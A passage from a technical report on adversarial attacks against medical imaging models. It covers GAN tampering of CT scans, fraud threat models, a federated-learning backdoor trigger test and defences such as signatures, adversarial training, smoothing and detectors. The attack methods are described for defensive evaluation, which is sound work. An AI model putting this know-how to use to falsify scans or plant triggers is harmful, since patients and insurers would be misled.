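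The billing examples rely on Finlayson's broad definition of an adversarial attack, which covers any data crafted to influence a model, including billing codes found by trial and error. Attacks are common by that definition, but the fact that clinics choose codes carefully is weak evidence that they would calculate changes to pixels. His better evidence is that some providers were already investing heavily in software to optimise their billing.

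### Altered CT scans that fooled radiologists

In the fraud argument, the altered image still looks right to a doctor, but Mirsky and colleagues changed what the doctor sees. Using a free public set of 888 CT scans, they trained one neural network to add lung nodules (small round growths that can be cancer) to scans and another to remove them. Each network redraws a small block of the lung to match the tissue around it.

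Three radiologists then read 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with some of them. The researchers had added cancers to 30 scans, removed cancers from another 30, and left 20 unchanged. They gave the same scans to a lung-screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. Afterwards they told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans, five with added cancers and five with cancers removed. The table shows how often the tampering worked, counting each reading of an altered scan separately.

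| Reader | Diagnosed an added cancer | Missed a removed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, before being told | 89 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Screening model | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Radiologists, after being told | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The paper's summary gives higher figures for removed cancers, 94% for the radiologists before they knew about the tampering and 100% for the model, but its per-patient results support only 90% and 87%. The radiologists and the model together made only one mistake on the 20 untouched scans, so the readers were not careless.

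Knowing about the tampering helped the radiologists recognize added cancers, but they also began to suspect genuine findings. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 15 readings of each kind.

When Mirsky and colleagues tried the cruder method of pasting ready-made cancers into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten as fake but also mistook three of ten genuine scans for fakes. The researchers contrast this result with their own method, which they say succeeds nearly every time. But the radiologist knew to look for fakes, so the fairer comparison is with the 9 out of 15 scans altered by their own method that got past readers who also knew.

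A radiologist is a safeguard against ordinary adversarial examples. If someone alters a chest X-ray so that only the software misses a pneumothorax, the radiologist can still see it. Removing a tumour from the scan itself defeats this safeguard because the radiologist and the software receive the same false image.

With a hospital's permission, the researchers also tested whether they could reach real scans. They put a small device on the network connection between a CT scanner and the archive and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The scanner sent one copy to an internal viewing service without encryption. It sent another to the archive using TLS, the standard protocol for secure connections, but the researchers could read that copy too. Staff passwords also crossed the network unencrypted. A digital signature on the scan could have revealed any change, but the researchers had never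 seen an archive system use one.

### Would anyone bother?

Anyone who can alter a scan in the archive could probably delete it, attach it to the wrong patient, or lock the whole archive. All of these are easier than calculating a change that fools a model. Finlayson doubts that people will hack diagnostic software to hurt patients. He points out that researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, and few people seemed motivated to do it.

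There is also no well-documented attack on a clinical model. In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues knew of no advanced attack in health care. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023) found none in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, their review of research on eye disease, but they reviewed open-access research papers, which are unlikely to report crimes. They also proposed joint tests to the owners of several commercial models, and every company declined. In February 2026, researchers at Karolinska Institutet described their example of an attack on an AI note-taker as hypothetical, "not a documented incident".

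One website, AI Security Wire, claims a real case. Its *Incident Report* says an attacker altered 340 to 400 chest X-rays at an English hospital trust over about six weeks, and that this was confirmed in May 2026. The report names neither the trust nor the AI supplier, and it links to no statement that a reader could check. The attacker supposedly designed the changes to produce confident negative results, yet, oddly, the supplier noticed the attack because too many scores fell in the middle of the range. Without confirmation from a named organisation, this shouldn't count as a documented case.

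The objection that attackers have simpler ways to cause harm assumes that harm is their goal. A dishonest clinic wants to be paid, and a sponsor wants a drug approved. A believable false result might help either of them, but deleting a scan would not.

These attackers also care about deniability. Staff notice a locked archive within minutes, but a wrong answer on a borderline image looks like an ordinary mistake. A hospital that has no trusted record of the original image cannot show that someone altered it. The lack of known cases is therefore less reassuring than it seems, though the possibility of undetected attacks is not evidence that they are happening.

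The argument from scale is weaker. Mirsky and colleagues' method runs automatically, so malware could alter many scans without an artist working on each one. But ransomware also works at scale, and criminals already know how to make money from it.

The objection is persuasive about intruders who want to injure patients, but much less so about people who profit from a false result. Much of the dispute may not matter to a hospital, because encryption, network separation and access control also protect against data theft and ransomware. It matters more when deciding whether to sign images, because signatures are mainly useful if someone might tamper with the images.

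The harder decision is how much to spend now on defences aimed only at tampering. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Bracing Medical AI Systems for Attacks* (2019), Jonathan Zittrain, who co-wrote the *Science* article, argues against rushing to anticipate everything that could go wrong with a new technology. The *Science* article warns that acting early could commit hospitals to defences against the wrong threats, but still recommends some modest steps.

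### Protections from the scanner to the model

The chest X-ray of the patient with a pneumothorax travels from the scanner's workstation to the archive, and from there to the AI server.

With encrypted DICOM transfer, the two machines agree on secret keys, the sender encrypts the file, and the receiver rejects data that changed on the way. This stops an intruder who has tapped the cable. It doesn't stop malware on either machine from altering the X-ray before the sender encrypts it or after the receiver decrypts it. It doesn't stop a dishonest clinic either, because the clinic is the sender. Administrators also need to check the encryption settings, because TLS 1.2, which the hospital in the CT-GAN study used, allows connections that leave the contents readable.

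A digital signature protects the file after it arrives. The scanner calculates a hash, a short string of characters that comes out completely different if one pixel changes by a single shade of grey, and signs it with a private key that no other machine has. Before the AI server accepts the X-ray, it recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the scanner's public key. DICOM files already have a place to store signatures. Developers can sign model files in the same way.

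Signatures reveal whether an intruder or insider has altered an X-ray in the archive, or a sponsor has altered trial scans after collecting them. They cannot reveal changes made before the scanner signed the image. Malware on the scanner's workstation could make such changes, and a clinic that puts a patterned sticker on its camera lens will still get a valid signature on every photograph.

The details of the check matter too:

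- The AI server has to reject unsigned images, or an attacker can simply remove the signature. A hospital with old scanners that cannot sign would then lose genuine X-rays.
- The signature has to cover the patient's identity as well as the pixels. Otherwise someone could attach a genuine X-ray to another patient.
- The server has to check the file before preprocessing, which changes the pixels legitimately. Malware that alters the image after the check will go unnoticed.

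Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest the simpler measure of storing a hash of each image when it is captured. Investigators could later compare it with the hash of the file that the model read. A mismatch would show that the file had changed, though this wouldn't block an altered X-ray. The hospital has to keep the hashes where someone with access to the archive can't rewrite them.

Device authentication establishes which machine is at the other end of a connection. In its basic form, DICOM identifies a machine by a short name that any other machine can copy. A stronger system gives each scanner, archive and server a digital certificate and a matching private key, and each machine checks the other's certificate before exchanging images. This stops an intruder's laptop from posing as the scanner or the archive, but it doesn't stop an attack by someone who has taken over the real scanner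 or by an employee who is authorized to use it. Certificates also expire, and if a hospital forgets to renew one, its X-rays may stop arriving.

Network separation puts the scanners, archive and AI server on their own part of the network, behind a firewall that allows only the connections they need. If a receptionist opens an infected email, the intruder cannot go straight from that computer to the archive. But the separation is rarely complete. Mirsky and colleagues explain that hospitals connect the archive to the wider network so that doctors can view scans and office staff can manage appointments. Separation also offers little protection against someone standing in the scanner room, where the researchers installed their device.

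Access control decides what each person or program may do once connected. A radiologist needs to read X-rays but not overwrite them, and the program that sends images to the AI server does not need to edit them. Individual accounts, a second login step and a log of every change make stolen passwords less useful and help identify an insider. They do not stop people from misusing permissions they need, so a technician who is allowed to correct images can also falsify them. Insiders may be a large part of the problem, since Mirsky and colleagues cite a report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on health care to internal threats.

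Query limits restrict how many images one account can run through the model in a given time. Some black-box attacks repeatedly submit slightly different versions of an image and use the changes in the score to decide what to alter next. Query limits slow these attacks, and so does showing only the label instead of the exact score. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski expected that a company might notice a dozen or so nearly identical photographs, and that such testing would be expensive.

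These limits mainly hinder an outsider or clinician who experiments on the live model. They have no effect on someone who prepares an altered image on a substitute model and submits it once, or on someone who removes a tumour from the scan without using the model. An overly strict limit could also delay genuine scans on a busy night in the emergency department.

### How many hospitals use them

Evidence on hospitals' use of encryption is old and limited. In 2019, the company that supplied the tested hospital's archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told Mirsky and colleagues that its hospitals did not turn on encryption inside their archive networks because "it is not common practice". It added that some archive systems did not support encryption. Other reasons for not encrypting were old scanners and databases, and a mistaken belief that an archive with no direct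 internet connection doesn't need encryption. A quick search by the researchers also found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet.

This evidence doesn't show what share of hospitals use any particular protection, and practice may have improved since. But hospitals often change their systems slowly. According to the 2018 preprint by Finlayson and colleagues, most hospitals in 2013 were still using disease codes published in 1978, although a replacement had existed since 1990. When Finlayson spoke to senior people at hospitals and insurers that were investing heavily in machine learning, most had never heard of adversarial examples.

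Hospital staff can test part of their own protection by changing one pixel in a signed test X-ray, sending it from the archive to the AI server, and seeing whether the server rejects it.

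## Training models to withstand altered inputs

If a clinic alters a patient's photograph before signing it, the photograph can still pass every check on the way to the model. The outcome then depends largely on how the model responds to the alteration.

Developers have two main ways to make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. In adversarial training, they alter images to fool the model while it is learning and teach it the right answers for them. In randomised smoothing, they run the model on many noisy copies of an image and use the most common answer. Smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee that the answer will stay the same, but only for very small changes to the image.

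### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst altered version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

- θ is the set of weights, and f(x + δ; θ) is the model's output for the altered image.
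- δ is the attacker's change, which may move each pixel by at most ε.
- L is the loss and y the correct label, as before.
- E is the average over all training images.

The maximum is the attacker's half of the problem and the minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. One training step then goes like this:

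1. The software takes a small batch of labelled images, for example 32 chest X-rays.
2. It holds the weights still and attacks each X-ray, often in ten small steps, keeping every pixel within ε of its original value.
3. It holds the altered X-rays still and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on them, using the original, correct labels.
4. It discards the altered X-rays and takes the next batch.

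The software has to calculate new attacks every time because each adjustment changes which alterations work best.

In the earlier linear example, the model gave a pneumothorax a probability of 0.82, for a loss of 0.20. After the attacker changed every pixel by one grey level, the probability was 0.39 and the loss 0.95. The size of the weight adjustment depends on how far the probability is from 1, so training on the altered X-ray changes the weights more than three times as much as training on the original would.

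Training on altered images also pushes the weights in a different direction. The attacker has darkened the pixels with positive weights and brightened those with negative weights, so each adjustment pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Weights on pixels that differ strongly between sick and healthy patients recover from this pull, but weights on pixels that differ only faintly keep shrinking. Halving all the weights would not help, because it would halve the original logit along with the attacker's effect on it.

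### The price in time and accuracy

Training against a ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to each weight update, so it takes roughly eleven times as long as ordinary training. A manufacturer needs this extra time whenever it retrains the model, and an update made with ordinary training may remove the protection. Developers can save time by using a one-step attack, but the model may then resist only one-step attacks.

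The loss of accuracy on unaltered images is more serious. Suppose thousands of pixels are each, on average, half a grey level brighter in X-rays of patients with a disease. Together, these pixels can help a model diagnose unaltered X-rays. But an attacker who can change each pixel by one grey level can darken the sick patients' images and brighten the healthy patients', which reverses the difference. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore these pixels, so it becomes less accurate on unaltered images.

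Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, measured this trade-off on chest X-rays, skin photographs and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina). They trained four ResNets, with 8 to 50 layers, on images altered by projected gradient descent, then attacked the networks with the same method. Their ε values go up to 10, so they aren't on the 0-to-1 pixel scale used elsewhere in this report. The table gives each network's accuracy after adversarial training.

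| Network | X-rays, unaltered | X-rays, ε = 10 | Skin, unaltered | Skin, ε = 1 | OCT, unaltered | OCT, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.0% | 82.1% | 88.1% | 82.4% | 78.1% | 47.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 88.3% | 74.1% | 89.6% | 74.5% | 71.0% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 84.9% | 73.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 61.1% | 89.6% | 74.9% | 88.7% | 68.0% |

At these perturbation sizes, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by more than 60 percentage points on X-rays, 73 on skin photographs and 46 on OCT scans. It lowered accuracy on unaltered X-rays by 3 to 12 points, from about 97% for all four networks with ordinary training. The drop on the other two tasks is less certain because the paper lists exactly the same accuracies for the four ordinarily trained ResNets on skin photographs as on OCT scans, which is probably a copying error.

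For ResNet-32, losing 12 points of accuracy means about 125 more wrong answers in every 1,000 ordinary X-rays. A hospital would be accepting those errors to guard against an attack that nobody has convincingly documented in a clinic. ResNet-8 loses only about 3 points, which might be acceptable to an insurer that receives images from clinics it can't supervise.

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard adversarial training of vision-language models often harms both their ability to generalise and the quality of their clinical reasoning. Measuring only the accuracy of a model's written answers can miss the loss in reasoning quality.

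### Do smaller networks resist better?

Ma and colleagues blamed the weakness of medical models on the size of ResNet-50, but they didn't test a smaller network. Rodriguez and colleagues did, giving five networks ordinary training until they were about equally accurate and then attacking them all.

The simplest model, a plain network with five layers, did far better than the rest. On chest X-rays at ε = 1, it was 88.4% accurate under projected gradient descent attacks, compared with 0.8% for ResNet-50. The gap was 93% to 44% on skin photographs at ε = 0.1 and 78% to 36% on OCT scans at ε = 2. The researchers advised hospitals that lack the expertise to defend a model to choose the smallest one that performs well enough.

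The gap between the best and worst networks was widest at these perturbation sizes and smaller at others. The five-layer network also differs from the ResNets in design, which may explain part of its lead. Among the ResNets, the 8-layer version was the most resistant on all three tasks, but there was little consistent difference between the versions with 20, 32 and 50 layers. On skin photographs, ResNet-50 did slightly better than ResNet-20.

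The pattern also weakened after adversarial training. As the table above shows, ResNet-8 was the most robust network on X-rays and skin photographs, but ResNet-50 was clearly the best on OCT scans, with and without an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that after adversarial training, the network with the best accuracy on unaltered images will probably be the most robust, and that size matters mainly when networks have similar accuracy on those images.

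No later study seems to have repeated the comparison on medical images with newer networks and attacks, so it's unclear whether the finding still holds. It's a sensible reason to prefer the smaller of two equally accurate models, but it doesn't replace testing the chosen model against attacks.

### Attacks that ignore the pixel limit

The maximum in the training formula covers only changes of up to ε per pixel. Rotating a photograph, adding a visible patch or slightly redrawing an image can change pixels by far more than ε, and the training does not specifically prepare the model for such changes.

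Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, built an attack of this kind with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. Their program converts an X-ray to the generator's compressed internal form, adds noise, and has the generator remove the noise and rebuild the image. The prompt has a placeholder where a disease name would go. The program repeatedly adjusts how the system's text component interprets the prompt until the rebuilt X-ray makes the diagnostic model fail. It does not change the generator or the diagnostic model. The attack is white-box because the adjustments use the diagnostic model's gradients.

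The rebuilt X-rays looked more like the originals than those from three conventional attacks, yet they reduced the models' performance more. For models that detect many chest diseases at once, AUC fell from 0.832 to 0.488 for DenseNet, from 0.781 to 0.453 for a ResNet, and from 0.799 to 0.444 for EfficientNet, all below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The researchers then tried to defend EfficientNet. Blurring the images raised its AUC under the new attack from 0.444 to only 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Retraining with 75% adversarial images raised it to 0.536, still close to guessing. Under the conventional attacks, the retrained model's AUC was between 0.581 and 0.599. Pal and colleagues don't give its AUC on unaltered X-rays, so it is unknown whether retraining made the model worse at reading them.

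The defence may have been weaker than it needed to be. The paper describes generating adversarial X-rays, adding them to the training set and retraining the model. It doesn't describe calculating new attacks as the weights change, which is the central step of the procedure above. A model can learn to recognise a fixed set of altered images and remain vulnerable to new ones.

Some of the labels may also have been wrong. A clinician who compared the images reached the same interpretation for 95.9% of them in a single-disease test, but only 73.8% in the multi-disease test. In the remaining 26.2%, the generator may have changed the visible signs of disease. If so, the model's new answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, and training it to give the old one would teach it something false. More than one clinician would need to compare the images to settle this.

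### Was the attack strong enough?

High robust accuracy can mean that a defence works or that the attack was weak. To interpret it, a reader needs the perturbation size, the accuracy on unaltered images, the threat model and the details of the attack, because small choices in the attack can greatly affect the result.

Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat (2026), in *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis*, describe Robust-MAIL, which combines adversarial training with randomness inside the network. It replaces some of the network's learned filters with random ones and adds noise to its attention. It draws new random values each time it processes an image, so the filters it uses differ from those the attacker used to calculate changes to the image.

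The researchers attacked Robust-MAIL at an ε of 4/255. Without any of its randomness, accuracy under projected gradient descent was zero on skin photographs and 2.6% on chest X-rays. The table shows the results with the full defence. The first column of figures is from MAIL, the undefended model, because the researchers don't report Robust-MAIL's performance on unaltered images.

| Images | MAIL, unaltered images | Robust-MAIL, projected gradient descent | Robust-MAIL, AutoAttack through a substitute |
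|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 99.4% | 65.6% | 78.6% |
| Tuberculosis chest X-rays | 99.3% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| Mammograms | 96.1% | 54.3% | 70.5% |
| Bowel tissue slides | 93.7% | 45.7% | 58.3% |
| CT slices of organs | 97.1% | 44.2% | 55.6% |
| Blood cells, for leukaemia | 97.1% | 84.4% | 87.5% |

Robust-MAIL beat six earlier defences in these tests. Its chest X-ray result looks useful, but its mammogram result of 54.3% is barely better than guessing between cancer and normal tissue.

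Even these figures may be too high, because the attack had an odd setting. Dhar and colleagues list a step size of 10/255, two and a half times the total change they allowed. Each step therefore pushes a pixel past the limit, and the projection returns it to one end of the allowed range, so the attack can't make the small corrections that projected gradient descent relies on. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences, normally runs mostly on the defended model itself, but the researchers ran it through a substitute network, which made the test much easier.

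Fime, Samiha and colleagues made the opposite mistake in *Secure yet fragile* (2026). They studied federated learning, in which hospitals train copies of a model on their own patients' data and send only the updated weights to a central server, which combines them. They used a model built on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and simulated five hospitals. The table gives the model's accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks when the server averaged the hospitals' weights.

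| Images | Unaltered | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices of organs | 90.1% | 77.0% | 64.4% | 49.1% |
| Bowel tissue slides | 84.7% | 37.8% | 20.3% | 12.4% |
| Kidney cells | 59.0% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

By the researchers' own measure of similarity, the changes were invisible at 0.01 and visible at 0.05.

The CT model's true robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 0.03 is probably lower than the table suggests, because the projected gradient descent attack could not use the full perturbation allowed. At ε = 0.01, ten steps of that attack reduced accuracy only to 77.0%, while the single-step fast gradient sign method reduced it to 66.3%. The ten-step attack should have been at least as strong, but each step was 0.0006, so together they could change a pixel by only 0.006. At ε = 0.03, the ten steps covered just a third of the limit.

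A second result is harder to believe. Retraining the whole CLIP network while letting each hospital keep its own normalisation settings gave 89.3% accuracy on CT slices under the strongest version of projected gradient descent, without any adversarial training. Robust-MAIL, which has several layers of defence, reached only 44.2% on the same collection of images, even though the perturbations were about a third of the size. The higher figure is more likely to reflect a weak attack than robustness the model gained by accident.

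Fime and colleagues also tested two defences that act when an image arrives, without retraining. They concluded that both reduced the harm, but their detailed results are less encouraging. Under projected gradient descent at ε = 0.01, the averaged model's accuracy on CT slices was 77.0% without a defence, 73.8% with CLIPure, which is meant to clean up the model's internal description of the image, and 21.0% with Test-Time Counter-Attack, which adds its own change to oppose the attacker's. On kidney cells, the averaged model with Test-Time Counter-Attack scored exactly 32.07% in all twelve combinations of attack and strength, probably because it gave the same answer to every image.

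In Florida Atlantic University's announcement of the study, *Secure Yet Fragile* (Nussbaum, 2026), Ahmed Imteaj, one of the researchers, warns that a weakness at one hospital can spread to the shared model. The best evidence for this is a separate poisoning test. When the weights were combined by simple averaging, a hidden trigger worked on 99.9% of marked tissue slides, but accuracy on ordinary slides fell to 18.7%, which any routine check would reveal. The attack would be much harder to spot with FedProx, another way of combining the weights, because accuracy on ordinary slides stayed at 76% while the trigger still worked about half the time.

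One result in the generated X-ray study is also a warning sign. Projected gradient descent reduced the AUC of the ResNet that looked for a single disease only from 0.756 to 0.745, although the altered images were visibly noisy. In the experiments by Finlayson and colleagues, the same type of attack reduced a ResNet's accuracy to zero.

A tester can catch many of these problems with a few checks. Adding steps and random starting points should not make an attack weaker, so the tester keeps adding them until accuracy stops falling. An attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If the tester removes the limit on ε, accuracy should collapse, because the attacker can replace the image with any other.

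The hardest test is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after studying the defence. Many published defences looked strong until someone tested them this way. For example, a developer might round pixel values before they reach the model. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow and the model appears invulnerable. A tester who knows this can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there and find changes that work. If the defence uses random filters, the tester can average the gradients over many random draws and look for a change that fools the model on most of them. Dhar and colleagues don't report an attack of this kind on Robust-MAIL.

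### A guarantee from noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the question of whether the tester was clever enough. The software adds random noise to an X-ray many times, runs the model on every noisy copy and reports the majority answer. If a model has two possible answers, no change smaller than R can alter the majority:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel.
- p is the probability that the model gives the majority answer on a noisy copy.
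- Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For p = 0.5 it is 0, and for p = 0.99 it is about 2.33.
- R is the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

The formula comes from treating every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the X-ray. The model's two answers divide the space into two regions, and a share p of the cloud lies in the "pneumothorax" region. The attacker moves the whole cloud by altering the X-ray, and the answer changes once half of the cloud lies outside that region.

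The attacker has to move the cloud the least when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement. If a share p of the cloud lies on the near side of a flat boundary, the boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre, a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). With a boundary of any other shape, the attacker has to move the cloud at least as far. The guarantee therefore holds whatever method the attacker uses and however much they know about the model.

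Suppose σ is 0.25 and the model finds the pneumothorax in 99% of noisy copies. Then R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, alters each pixel by 0.58/224, or about two-thirds of a grey level. The attack in the linear example changed every pixel by 1/255, for a total size of 224/255, or 0.88. This is larger than R, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, though the attack could still fail.

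With the same noise, p would have to be about 0.9998 to cover that attack. Alternatively, the developer could raise σ to 0.38. But noise with a σ of 0.25 already shifts a typical pixel by about 64 grey levels, which could easily hide the fine line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung. Smoothing works only if the model stays accurate on noisy images, a requirement that *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2025) also identifies for models that combine images and text.

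Smoothing is also slow because the developer has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. Even if the model gives the same answer every time, it takes 688 copies to be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. Confirming a p of 0.9998 would take more than 30,000. The delay may be acceptable for a skin photograph that an insurer checks overnight, but would be hard to justify for an X-ray in the emergency department.

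The guarantee is weakest for borderline patients. If only 60% of the noisy copies receive the majority answer, R is 0.06. The majority answer can still be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover a rotated photograph or a rebuilt X-ray if the total change exceeds R.

### The worst change and the usual one

Robust accuracy and the smoothing guarantee both concern the worst change within a limit. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that this may not represent real medical use very well. They prefer probabilistic robustness, the probability that a model still gives the right answer after a random change:

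R(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, where δ is random and no larger than γ

This R is a probability, unrelated to the distance R in smoothing. The tester chooses which random changes to include and how likely each one is. The p in smoothing is a similar quantity, measured with one particular kind of noise.

The two measures can give opposite results. In the linear example, random changes of one grey level per pixel would almost never alter the answer, so the model's probabilistic robustness would be nearly 100%. An attacker could still flip the diagnosis with changes of the same size.

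Zhang and colleagues tested two networks on slides of bowel tissue with nine possible labels, using the kinds of image damage that cameras and slide scanners cause. ResNet-18 was 90.7% accurate on clean slides. Its probabilistic robustness was 66% when the image was out of focus, 40% with motion blur, and 63% and 77% for the two directions of brightness change. ResNet-50 scored 72%, 41%, 68% and 77% on the same four tests. The smaller network, ResNet-18, had no advantage, though random damage is a different test from the attacks Rodriguez and colleagues used.

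A pathology department choosing a slide scanner needs to know how often ordinary blur or poor lighting will produce a wrong answer. Probabilistic robustness measures this, provided the random changes in the test resemble those in the department's own slides. For most hospitals, these everyday flaws are a more urgent concern than deliberate attacks because they are much more common.

An insurer needs to know whether a clinic that profits from a wrong diagnosis could produce one by altering a particular patient's image. The model's average accuracy over random changes to the image is little help. If one random change in 10,000 altered the diagnosis, the model would score 99.99%, but a clinic that could submit unlimited images would find such a change in about 10,000 tries, and in far fewer if it had the model's weights.

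## Detecting altered inputs and checking results during use

A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it to resist altered images, but the hospital may be able to check each image as it arrives, or each result before a doctor sees it. The main kinds of check differ in what they need from the model.

| Defence | What goes in | What comes out | Can a hospital add it to a purchased product? |
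|---|---|---|---|
| Activation detector | Numbers from inside the network as it processes the image | A score for how suspicious the image is | Only if the manufacturer gives access to the inside of the network |
| Input filter | The image | A cleaned image, which goes on to the model | Yes, if the hospital controls the route to the model |
| Group of models | The same image, sent to several models | An answer, and a measure of how much the models disagree | Yes, if it can buy several products for the same task |

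None of these requires retraining the purchased model. But a filter changes the preprocessing, so adding one creates a new model version that needs a new accuracy test.

### Detectors that look inside the network

Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers called activations. A small alteration can leave an X-ray looking the same but produce activations unlike those of any ordinary X-ray. An activation detector checks for these unusual activations.

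Ma and colleagues tested four such detectors in 2019. The most successful used kernel density, which measures how closely an image's activations resemble those of training images with the same label. With a minus sign that seems to be missing from the published formula, it is:

KD(x) = average over i of exp(−‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

- z(x) is the list of activations for image x, taken from near the end of the network.
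- xᵢ is a training image with the label that the model has just given x.
- ‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖ is the distance between the two lists.
- σ sets how quickly the resemblance fades with distance.

A training image with identical activations contributes 1 to the average, one at a distance of σ contributes 0.37, and one at 3σ contributes about 0.0001. The detector flags an X-ray labelled "healthy" if its average is very low, because its activations don't resemble those of other healthy X-rays.

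Ma and colleagues ran four white-box attacks on eye, chest and skin images, then used AUC to measure how well each detector distinguished altered images from unaltered ones. A detector based on kernel density scored above 99% in all 12 tests. Another, based on the distances to an image's nearest neighbours, was less reliable, scoring from 65% to 99.6%. They think the altered images stood out because the attacks had shifted the model's attention from the diseased area to irrelevant parts of the image.

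Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on the others, with an AUC of 100% every time. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the unaltered test images had also been used in training. The attacks also weren't designed to avoid detection, and Ma and colleagues warned that future ones might produce activations that look normal. Detectors generally perform worse against attackers who know about them and design their changes to evade them.

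Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* that even a perfect detector can only reject an altered image and can't supply the right diagnosis.

### Adding noise to see whether the answer holds

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a newer detector that needs only the model's score, so a hospital could add it to a product that reports one. The detector adds weak random noise to the image eight times and takes the median change in the score. It flags the image if the median is more than twice the standard deviation of the changes that noise causes in unaltered images.

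The method assumes that an altered image lies in a small region where the model is wrong, surrounded by similar images on which it is right. Random noise moves the image out of that region, and the score shifts back towards the correct answer. This detector would fail on the simple linear model described earlier, which has no such regions, because noise has the same small effect on every image's score, altered or not.

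The researchers tested three networks on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and eye photographs. The table gives the share of altered images detected, followed by the share of unaltered images wrongly flagged, averaged over four attacks.

| Network | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI | Eye photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
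| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

Overall, the method detected 94.8% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of unaltered ones. It did worst on eye photographs altered with the fast gradient sign method, detecting 81.7% of them.

These figures leave out failed attacks and images the model had misread before the attack. When the researchers included all 624 chest X-rays in the test set for ResNet50V2, detection fell to 86.1%, and false alarms were 3.0%. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable because they didn't change a diagnosis, but a hospital can't leave out the images its model misreads.

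The attacks may also have been unusually easy to detect. Each one stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, so many altered images were probably close enough to the cutoff for a little noise to change the answer back. An attacker could instead keep altering the image until the model was confident in the wrong answer. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska didn't test an attack that adapts to their method, though they claim that nobody can craft one.

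The check is at least cheap. It runs the model nine times per image, far fewer than randomised smoothing needs.

### Cleaning the image first

Filters are meant to remove an attacker's changes from an image before the model processes it. Some blur or compress the image, and others use a second network trained to remove the changes. Dong and colleagues consider the loss of diagnostic detail the main risk, because the important part of a medical image may occupy only a few pixels. Smoothing a chest X-ray to remove an attack could also erase the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

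MedRDF makes many noisy copies of an image, removes the noise from each with a denoising program, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. This resembles randomised smoothing, except that the model receives denoised images instead of very noisy ones. MedRDF also gives the doctor a confidence score.

Some simpler filters weakened MedFocusLeak, the attack on report-writing models, while others did almost nothing against X-rays rebuilt by an image generator.

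A filter used alone raises no alarm, so a hospital might never learn that someone was sending it altered images. The hospital could get a warning by running the model on each image before and after filtering and flagging any large change in the score.

### Models that disagree

Several models trained for the same task can read the same image, and their disagreement can raise an alert. One measure of disagreement is:

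D = H(average of the answers) − average of H(each answer)

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain an answer is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Suppose one model gives a 90% probability of an irregular heartbeat and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each model's own answer has an entropy of 0.33, so D, the difference, is about 0.37. If both models give 50%, D is zero because they agree, even though both are unsure. D is also zero if an attack makes both models give 10%, so both can be wrong without raising an alert.

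Models trained on the same task tend to share weaknesses, so one attack can easily fool several of them. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tried to make the models in a group differ by penalising networks for relying on the same features and training them on different frequency bands of the heart trace. They then tested the group with white-box attacks designed to fool every network at once.

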